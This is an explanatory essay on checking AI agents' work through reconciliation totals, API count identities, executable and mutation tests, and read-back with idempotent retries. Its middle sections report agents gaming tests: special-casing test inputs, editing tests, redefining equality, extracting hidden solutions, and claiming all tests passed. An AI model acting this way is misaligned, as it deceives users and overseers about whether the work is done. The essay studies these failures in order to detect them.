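A separate money total for each supplier would catch some of the errors that cancel out in an overall total. If two invoices have their suppliers swapped, both suppliers' totals will be wrong unless the invoices are for the same amount. Two wrong amounts can cancel only if they belong to the same supplier. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated town, where the change in each agent's balance had to equal the sum of that agent's transactions. This check can expose errors that a total for the whole town would miss.

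All 91 runs of that simulation passed the balance check, but in 18 of them two counts of the text the models had produced did not match. These were false alarms, because one count included malformed replies and the other left them out. The same thing would happen in an accounts department if the clerk added up amounts with VAT and the program added up net amounts.

The last error in the table is missing from both sides, so only an outside record, such as the supplier's statement, can reveal it.

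### Two routes, and code to do the adding

The two totals must also come from different sources. If a program adds up the amounts that the agent read from the invoices and compares the sum with the ledger, both totals include 1,840 and match. The first total has to come from a clerk, a separate reading program or the data fields of electronic invoices. A clerk who takes five seconds per amount would need about 83 minutes a month. The invoice count takes almost no work if the mail system keeps one, but it shouldn't come from the agent's own report of how many it received.

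*TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, shows how correct arithmetic can give a wrong total. One example takes a ledger with 40 records of kitchen range hoods and adds a second version of one record, with a quantity of 25 instead of 43. Claude Sonnet 5 used code to add up the quantities and reported 1,176 units. The true total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which version was right. Comparing the number of rows with a count of 40 stored before the change would have exposed the extra row.

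A model that does the adding itself introduces further errors. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented businesses, and asked them to write ledger entries and a final balance sheet. It then compared each model's balance sheet with one that a program computed from that model's entries.

On 480 ordinary tasks, DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was correct 6.7% of the time, while the program's was correct 47.3% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5 had no gap, with both versions correct about 46% of the time, so newer models may well add reliably. But code does the same addition with almost no compute and leaves no doubt about the arithmetic.

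The experiments also suggest that the harness should run this code itself. Models given a calculator rarely used it, and prompting Gemini 3 Flash to work step by step or check its result changed its score by at most 2.5 points. When the harness computed the balance sheet and returned the differences, the share of corrected sheets that were right was 30 to 33 percentage points higher for three models.

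That feedback had a side effect on bundles with contradictory documents, where the correct response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. After seeing the differences, models tended to make the numbers agree. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right contradiction 52 percentage points less often, and Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often. A harness could avoid the need for this repair by producing the balance sheet directly from the entries.

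However, adding the entries correctly doesn't fix errors in the entries themselves. Even when the program did the adding, the balance sheets from DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5 were wrong more than half the time. In a smaller set of tasks, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, an error that can't be detected by checking totals.

### The count identity

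When an agent asks an API how many records meet a condition, there may be no other source to check the answer against. Dip and colleagues have the harness check it by sending extra queries to the same API.

Let C be the condition to test, G all the other conditions in the query, and N the number of records the API reports. Every record that meets G either meets C or doesn't, and no record does both. Therefore:

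N(G and C) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

For example, suppose a ledger holds 1,000 invoices, of which 212 are unpaid. Keller, a supplier, sent 31 of them, and 7 of those 31 are unpaid. The agent queries the ledger for the number of unpaid invoices from Keller, and the harness tests the supplier condition.

| What the API does | Unpaid, Keller | Unpaid, not Keller | Unpaid | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
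| Applies both conditions | 7 | 205 | 212 | 7 + 205 = 212, passes |
| Ignores the supplier | 212 | 212 | 212 | 212 + 212 ≠ 212, fails |
| Ignores the payment status | 31 | 969 | 1,000 | 31 + 969 = 1,000, passes |

If the API ignores the tested condition, all three counts equal N(G). The test then becomes N(G) + N(G) = N(G), which holds only if N(G) is zero. In that case the API's answer of zero is correct anyway.

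In the last row, the API returns 31 instead of 7, but the test passes because the API ignored the payment status, which the test didn't check. A test of payment status fails, because the API returns 31 paid, 31 unpaid and 31 in total. The harness therefore has to test each condition separately, which takes two extra queries per condition.

The identity assumes that every record clearly meets the condition or doesn't. Dip and colleagues use only these two groups, so missing values can cause a false alarm. If three of 212 unpaid invoices have no supplier recorded, a database might correctly report 7 from Keller and 202 from others, and the test would fail because the sum is 209. *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes an earlier, similar test for database software that has a third group for missing values. That test found 175 bugs in widely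 used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, including 77 that produced wrong results.

Live data can also change between queries. Li and colleagues saw one total drop from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 within two calls. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

### Fifteen research APIs

Dip and colleagues also tested how 15 public research APIs respond to plausible mistakes in a filter's name. They queried each API with the correct name and with two or three wrong ones. Ten APIs responded to at least one wrong name with status 200 and the same count as a query with no filter. The table lists five of these APIs.

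| API | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (bioactive molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI Gene (genes) | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search (software) | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

An attentive reader might question the ChEMBL count, but 18,185 wildlife sightings look as plausible as 11,212.

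Three of the ten APIs also ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. Of the 14 APIs whose page size limits the researchers could test, six returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error. One of them, ClinicalTrials.gov, had rejected the wrong filter names. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs returned a normal status and a wrong result for at least one plausible mistake.

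The survey doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. On nine of these APIs, seven open-weight models answered correctly in 92.1% of runs when they had the right documentation. When the documentation contained one slightly wrong filter name, 89.8% of runs ended with a wrong count.

### What each check costs and catches

The lowest-overhead defence against a wrong filter name is to compare the request with the API's published list of parameters before sending it, which needs no extra query. In the test with the wrong documentation, this check reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% of runs, because the agent received an error and could often correct the request. The check can't detect a typo in the value of a valid parameter.

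A second check, the value swap, repeats the query with a different filter value, such as another supplier. If the count stays the same, the API has probably ignored the filter. The value swap takes one extra query per filter and caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the survey. It can raise a false alarm if two suppliers have the same number of invoices. In 15 probes with mistyped values, either the value swap or the count identity, depending on the API, flagged every ignored filter and raised no alarm on the correct spellings.

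Dip and colleagues measured the cost of the count identity on 36 counting tasks with two or three conditions each. They ran the harness without a model and inserted six types of fault into a test API.

| Conditions tested | Extra queries per clean result | Faulty results flagged | Wrong counts let through, share of faulty results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last one only | 2.0 | 88.0% | 8.8% |
| One at random | 2.0 | 88.4% | 8.6% |
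| Two at random | 4.0 | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| All | 5.2 | 97.2% | 0% |

No version flagged a clean result. The full test missed 2.8% of the faulty results, but in those cases the ignored condition made no difference to the count. If the test stops at the first failure, a faulty result needs only 2.3 extra queries. A clean result still needs all 5.2, so an API that charges for each query would cost about six times as much to use.

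The identity also isn't available for every operation. Of 84 operations documented for 13 public APIs, 25 allow it and 56 allow a value swap.

The detection rate was much lower for six other fault types that the researchers wrote after fixing the method. The harness caught 60% of the 132 wrong counts that the API returned and let 53 through. It also withheld 43 of the 84 correct counts. A failed test proves that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but the wrong one may be an extra count that the agent never asked for.

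### Faults that keep the identity true

The identity can't detect an API that consistently misreads a condition. Suppose a search for "Keller" also finds suppliers whose names begin with those letters, and Kellermann has 4 unpaid invoices. The API reports 11 unpaid invoices for "Keller" and 201 for everyone else, which add up to the correct 212. Dip and colleagues included a similar fault, in which the API matched word stems instead of exact words. This fault produced 32 wrong counts, and the test missed all of them. They also built an API that adjusted its other answers to support a false count, and the full test flagged at most 2.8% of its results.

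The agent can also send the wrong query. Dip and colleagues replayed the final queries behind 60 wrong answers that their harness had let through on real APIs. The count identity would have caught only 8 of them. In 14 cases the agent had left out a condition, and in the other 38 it had written a different but self-consistent query, such as one that searched for plain words instead of using a specific field. Other checks had already missed these errors, so the identity would probably catch a larger share of all wrong answers. It gave no false alarms on 49 correct answers.

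Li and colleagues found an especially consistent example in a car-listing API whose documentation mentioned only "used" and "new" cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 calls. The counts for "used" and "not used" would still add up to the total number of cars, because the API applied the condition correctly. Finding this error requires comparing the query with what the user asked for.

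## Executable tests, and deliberate errors that test the checks

When an agent writes code, someone can express the user's request as executable tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If they differ, the test program exits with an error code, and the harness can block the change even if the agent reports success.

Suppose the accounts department asks a coding agent for a function that splits an invoice into equal monthly instalments, with all amounts in whole cents. The agent writes:

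```
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. For Keller's invoice of 148,000 cents (1,480 euros) and three instalments, the function returns 49,333 three times. That adds up to 147,999, so Keller gets one cent too little. Nothing crashes, and a payment program would accept the list.

### Examples, properties and reference programs

An example-based test specifies one input and the expected output. A developer might test that splitting 148,000 cents into four instalments gives four payments of 37,000. The faulty function passes, because 148,000 is divisible by 4. The same test with three instalments would fail, but the developer has to think to try an amount that doesn't divide evenly.

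A property-based test checks a condition that must hold for every input by running the code on hundreds of random inputs. Here, the instalments must add up to the total. Two thirds of all whole amounts don't divide evenly by three, so random inputs expose the error almost at once, and nobody has to work out the expected instalments for each input. But a function that returned 148,000, 0 and 0 would also pass. The developer can rule that out by also requiring that no two instalments differ by more than a cent.

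A test can also run the new code and a trusted older program on the same inputs and report any difference, which requires no expected outputs or properties. If the old program adds the leftover cent to the first instalment and the new code adds it to the last, both properties hold but the comparison fails. However, this method only works if a trusted program exists, and it treats that program's bugs as correct.

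### What the author of a test didn't think of

Testers call the source of the right answer an oracle. In the example, the oracle is the developer's expected list, the properties or the older program. The oracle problem is that most software has no oracle covering every input and requirement, so a test usually catches only errors its author thought of.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches by AI agents left out the conversion to text but still passed the test, because "secret" is already text. These patches fail when the password is a number.

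The tests can also share a wrong assumption with the code. In one of Wu's incidents, the tests used a heading format that the real calling program never produces. All 12 tests passed while the live system sent three message windows instead of four.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this sometimes happens with tests from open-source projects, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. Such a test raises a false alarm when an agent solves the problem differently.

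### Patches that pass and are still wrong

The Django task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the problem report and the code, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests.

Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened these tests in two stages. First, a program traced which lines of code each fix affects, and a language model wrote tests for lines that no test had run. Second, a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to reject them.

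The researchers reran 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 20% of these patches (2,184), including 83 of the top agent's 394, which lowered its score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some rejections may be mistakes, because language models wrote the new tests and decided, by majority vote of three, which alternative patches were correct. The procedure reduces this risk by loosening tests that reject a patch judged correct.

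A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The same method strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 46%.

Some patches introduce errors outside the requested fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the patches it classed as certainly wrong to faulty additional changes in the program's behaviour.

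### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they consider more than whether the tests pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, and 265 of those changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

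Maintainers can also disagree about whether code is good, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

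Half is too high an estimate of how many changes are wrong. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may well be smaller for the models of late 2026.

A failed test was much stronger evidence than a passed one. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch among them for only one problem.

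### Agents that fit the code to the test

An agent can also pass a test by doing something the user didn't want. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the task's description, for example by requiring that 7 is not a prime number. The instructions gave the description priority and forbade changes to the tests. An honest solution can't pass such a test, so any agent that passes has cheated.

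GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but on only 2.9% of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested newer models on 20 small tasks, with 120 attempts per model. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description.

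| Model | Attempts with cheating, of 120 | Cheating attempts with a clear explanation in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | none needed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | none needed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

The last column indicates how many of these errors are silent. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated equally often, but a user of Kimi K3 would usually learn which test was wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash typically added a line of code for the exact input in the test, then correctly reported that all tests passed.

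These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's tests, but in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) it cheated on 39 of 180 altered LiveCodeBench tasks (21.7%). Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All 39 of Sonnet's cheats were on the 90 tasks with one altered value. The other 90 had tests that contradicted each other, which a single special case can't satisfy.

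Newer models are not reliably more honest about tests. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, found that current frontier models are still highly prone to cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend with capability in one of its evaluations and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them.

Instructions that give an agent an acceptable way to report a flawed test can greatly reduce cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Ozer and Nti added two sentences to their instructions. The first gave the description priority and told the agent to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. The second said that reporting such a conflict was acceptable.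 None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts.

Letting agents ask for a human had less consistent effects. It reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. All these tasks were impossible by design, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

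### Tests that agents write for their own code

An agent can write tests when none exist, but those tests often repeat its mistakes. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked the same models to write tests. They counted a fault as detected if the faulty program failed a test that the benchmark's reference program passed.

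Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone detected 25%. The researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary faults.

The models seem to have taken the expected results from the code. In a related test, adding the task description to the code improved a model's detection by only 1.9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step or verify their own tests didn't close the gap. A harness can avoid the problem by requesting the tests in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the code.

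Many of the tests that models write may be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test for a reported bug as correct only if it reproduced the bug and passed once the right fix was in place. Plain requests to a model produced correct tests 13% of the time, and a more elaborate method raised this to 23–46%.

Some of the test files also contain few real checks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote enough test files to compare, and those files contained more lines that print a value than assertions. A printed value helps only if the agent reads it and notices the error.

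That may be one reason writing more tests made little difference. When Chen and colleagues told four models to write more or fewer new test files, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 per model, a change that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

### Keeping some tests from the agent

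An agent can't easily fit its code to a test it has never read. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved performance, but agents could still write special cases into their code to pass the tests.

A better arrangement uses two sets of tests. The agent works with the visible set, and the harness uses a held-out set for the final verdict. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a held-out test does both in one query.

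Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had one. Gaps also grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the visible tests' inputs in a table.

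Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Much of the gap may instead be ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. Either way, the user gets a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

Held-out tests stop working if the harness returns every failure with its details, because the agent can then fit its code to them. The agent also must not have access to the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions and exploited bugs in the test environment during METR's evaluation.

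### Mutation testing and seeded errors

Passing tests do not show how many errors the tests would miss. Mutation testing estimates this by putting deliberate errors into working code. A program makes one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reruns the tests. If at least one test fails, the change counts as caught. The program repeats this many times, and the share of changes caught is the mutation score.

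Here is a correct version of the instalment function, which adds the leftover cents to the first instalments:

```
def split(total, n):
    base, extra = divmod(total, n)
    return [base + 1] * extra + [base] * (n - extra)
```

The table shows the results of three deliberate changes. The example is the test with four instalments, and the properties are the correct sum and the one-cent limit. The older program also adds leftover cents to the first instalments.

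| Deliberate change | Example | Properties | Older program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the second `base` in the last line with `base + 1` | caught | caught | caught |
| Drop the `+ 1` | missed | caught | caught |
| Add the leftover cents to the last instalments | missed | missed | caught |

The example has a mutation score of 1 in 3, the properties 2 in 3, and the comparison 3 in 3. Some changes have no effect, such as writing `1 + base` for `base + 1`. The developer has to leave these out of the count, because no test can catch them.

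Many teams instead measure coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. Coverage is a poor substitute because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests that models wrote from the task description ran 96% to 99% of the lines on average but detected only a quarter of the faults.

The same method works for checks on data, where the deliberate errors are called seeded errors. An accounts department could copy last month's ledger, change 20 entries and run its checks on the copy, so that no wrong entry reaches the bank. If the checks flag 18 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Flagging 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 93%.

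A detection rate measured on seeded errors applies only to similar errors, because the rate depends on the mix. It also helps if someone other than the person who wrote the check chooses the errors. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector for tool results did much worse on faults from someone who hadn't seen its list of properties.

### Estimating the errors that two checks missed

When two checks examine the same work, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many real errors both missed. Suppose check A finds 18 wrong entries among the month's invoices, check B finds 15, and 12 entries are on both lists. Together, they found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 different errors.

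B found 12 of the 18 errors on A's list, or two thirds. If B finds two thirds of all errors, then its 15 errors are two thirds of the total, which must be 22.5. As a formula:

estimated total = errors A found × errors B found / errors both found = 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

The checks have found 21 errors, so about 1.5 remain unseen. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count the marked ones in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

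The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. But some errors are usually harder for both checks to find. Suppose the month also contains ten duplicate invoices, and both checks only compare each entry with its own invoice. Neither check finds any of the ten, so the lists and the estimate of 22.5 stay the same, but the true total is about 32. When two checks tend to miss the same errors, B finds a larger share of A's list than of all errors, which makes the estimate too low.

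If the checks specialise in different errors, fewer errors appear on both lists and the estimate is too high. With only 2 shared errors, it would be 135. False alarms also distort the result, so somebody has to confirm the errors before counting them.

Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. If 10 errors were on both lists instead of 12, the estimate of unseen errors would rise from 1.5 to 4. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

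*Context Engineering* corrects for small samples by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. For the invoices, this gives 22.4. The corrected formula also gives a result when the lists don't overlap, but that result can be misleading. In one of the work's examples, one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 errors, and the formula gives a total of 12. That would mean no errors remained undetected, but a reviewer who found nothing provides no evidence of what the other missed.

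A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the work is clean.

### Checks that ran an empty string

These estimates hold only if the checks run. In Wu's personal-assistant system, a program read the code for each governance check from one field of a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty string. Running an empty string raises no error, so all 67 checks passed for months.

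Wu found the problem through sabotage validation, which is mutation testing applied to a live system. For every new check, somebody deliberately breaks the rule it should enforce, confirms that the check fails, and then undoes the change. One new check still passed after the sabotage, which led Wu to the other 67. The same routine exposed checks that searched for some text and found it in their own code.

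Reporting can also hide broken checks. An earlier summary function in the system counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and reported that all invariants held. In the accounts department, somebody could submit a duplicate invoice to a test ledger each week and confirm that the gate rejects it and that the rejection appears in the report.

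Inserting deliberate errors tests the checks only against errors that somebody has imagined. In Wu's audit of 15 incidents, the checks already in place would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. The checks added after each incident would largely block a recurrence in 13 of the 15.

Selection partly explains the zero, as it does the near-zero share for Wu's unit tests. The contrast is still plausible, because each new check describes a mistake that has already happened.

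When Wu turned the lesson from a mistake into an automatic check of the whole code base, that mistake did not recur before the eight-week study ended. Fixing a mistake in only one place gave much less protection. Two days after a missing import was fixed in one script, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight scripts.

Wu also tried to find gaps before they caused incidents by deliberately breaking the live code in 16 ways. Ten of these repeated known incidents, and six tested suspected blind spots. The system caught all 16, but only after the six new scenarios had led to additional checks.

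## Read-back: confirming that an action happened

Developers can test code hundreds of times before anyone relies on it, but an agent pays an invoice once, in the live system. Pilots use read-backs for instructions this important. They repeat the air traffic controller's instruction, such as a new altitude, and the controller corrects any difference.

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of radio calls. Pilots wrongly read back nine of the controllers' 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77%), giving a wrong radio frequency eight times and a wrong altitude once. A similar study from 1993 found an error rate of 0.76%. The controllers corrected seven of the nine errors, a detection rate of 78%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 94%.

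Hospitals use the same procedure for orders and test results given by telephone. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's rule is that the receiver writes down the whole order, reads it back and waits for the caller to confirm it. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of read-back on 822 calls from laboratories. It exposed and corrected 29 errors (3.5%), though we don't know how many it missed. Read-back took 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of telephone time for each error found.

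### Repeating the plan and reading the state

"Read-back" can mean two checks. An agent can repeat its plan before it acts, so that the person who gave the task can correct a misunderstanding. After the action, a program can read the state of the system to confirm that the intended change took effect, which catches actions that failed.

Repeating the plan works only if the other person listens. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, analysed 386 incident reports. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read the instruction back wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In 25% there was no read-back. Another 18% were mainly cases where the pilot correctly repeated a wrong instruction and the controller didn't notice the mistake. These shares don't describe ordinary radio traffic, because people rarely report an error that someone corrects at once. But a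 clerk who gets the question "Pay Keller 1,840 euros for invoice 4417?" among fifty others could also easily miss an error and click "yes".

Long messages make read-back less reliable. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) found that pilots made more read-back errors when an air traffic controller's message covered two or more topics. A confirmation request should therefore contain the supplier, invoice number and amount, and little else.

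An agent may not carry out a plan correctly, or at all, even after the customer confirms it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline customer who agreed to pay $69, but the agent charged $209. In several other runs, the customer confirmed a cancellation or a transfer to a human, but the agent never made the tool call. In some of those runs, the simulator had ended the conversation too early. Reading the state exposes both kinds of failure. In the telecom tasks, where customers could look at their own phones, false success was rare.

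### A response is not an effect

Reading a tool's response is not always enough to confirm that an action happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response, which the agent receives, from the effect, which is the change in the outside system, and describes four cases in which the two can differ. The table applies these cases to the payment of Keller's invoice.

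| Case | What happens | What the agent may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost | A timeout |
| Delayed visibility | The bank makes the payment, but its payment list is a few minutes old | A search result with no payment |
| Partial success | The bank stores the payment without the invoice number | A success code |
| Conflict with another writer | A clerk has changed Keller's record since the agent read it, so the system rejects the request | An error |

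Retrying after a timeout pays Keller twice if the first request went through. Many programs retry automatically, before they report any error to the model. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested such retries in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. With automatic retries, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A harness should therefore switch off automatic retries for any action that would do harm if repeated.

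### Verify before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues propose putting a wrapper around the tool, which would read the current state before sending anything again. If a payment timed out, for example, the wrapper would check whether it had gone through before retrying it.

1. Before the first attempt, the harness stores the postcondition: the bank shows exactly one payment to Keller, for 1,480 euros, with the reference 4417. It also creates an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
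2. The harness sends the payment with the key and gets no reply within 30 seconds.
3. It waits briefly, then runs a verifier, a program that compares the bank's records with the postcondition. The verifier only reads, so running it again does no harm.
4. If the answer is "true", the payment is there. The harness reports success and sends nothing.
5. If the answer is "false", the payment is missing. The harness sends the request again with the same key.
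6. If the answer is "unknown", for instance because the bank's list is older than the request, the harness waits and reads again.

The postcondition has to be complete. A verifier that only looks for a payment to Keller would accept last month's payment, or one for the wrong amount.

The published procedure needs two changes. It runs the verifier only after an ambiguous response, so it doesn't check a partial success that returns a success code, or the medical-records tool's reports of changes it never made. For payments, the harness should read the state after every attempt, even if it appears to succeed. The procedure also returns "failure" when its attempts run out, even if the last answer was "unknown". The harness should return "unknown" in that case, because an agent that receives "failure" might pay Keller by another route when the first payment may already have gone through.

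### What 300 runs showed

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row and create a matching record. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs. At the high fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35% and that of a partial success was 15%.

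| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, no wrapper | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Success, no wrapper | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

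Overall, duplicates occurred in 74 of 150 runs without the wrapper and 18 of 150 with it. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six settings. Success improved significantly only for the customer task at the high fault level.

With the wrapper, every run of the customer task counted as a success at the high fault level, even though a fifth of them contained a duplicate. The published postcondition checks the customer's status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages, so it breaks the rule that a postcondition must be complete.

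A smaller test suggests that most of the benefit comes from not resending the request. On the customer task at the medium fault level, an agent that retried blindly produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. The full wrapper reduced this to 28%, and a version that checked the state but never retried reduced it to 20%. The difference between 28% and 20% could be due to chance.

The experiment used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and handwritten verifiers. The runs without the wrapper also used instructions to retry without checking and to leave out the key, so the experiment compared the wrapper with deliberately bad behaviour. Newer models behave better by default.

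Li tried a version of the wrapper on four newer models. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once hardly changed for three of them (79% to 78%, 77% to 77% and 74% to 73%) and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest. Even without a wrapper, strong models often read the state before retrying. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models in Li's main test produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs, though their instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. In a comparison of six models, removing that instruction raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back could resolve.

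Mansoor and colleagues don't report how many extra calls the wrapper makes. In Li's test, the average stayed at 8.7 tool calls per run, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) rose about 1%. For a strong model, the wrapper is therefore a safeguard that adds little computation and has a small benefit.

### When the first request is still on its way

Reading back the state is unreliable while the first request is still running. For example, the verifier finds no payment, so the harness sends another, and then the first one also goes through. The six strongest models Li tested produced duplicates in 56% of such runs.

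*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that can produce a timeout followed by "not found". The table shows how many payments Keller would end up with in each.

| What happened to the first request | Send again with the same key | Send again with a new key or none | Don't send again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and can't take effect later | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still running | 1 | 2 | 1 |
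| It went through, but the list is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only retrying with the original key gives the right result in every row. Without that key, retrying is safe only if an authoritative source confirms that the first request had no effect and can't take effect later.

Li proves that a retry rule that relies only on reads can't guarantee that a payment goes through exactly once, unless somebody knows the longest time a request can take. Suppose the rule always completes the payment within time T when the first request never runs. To do that, it must send a second request by time T. Now suppose the first request does run, but takes longer than T plus the delay before new payments appear in the list. Until then, every read gives the same result as if the request had never run, so the rule sends the second request and both payments go through.

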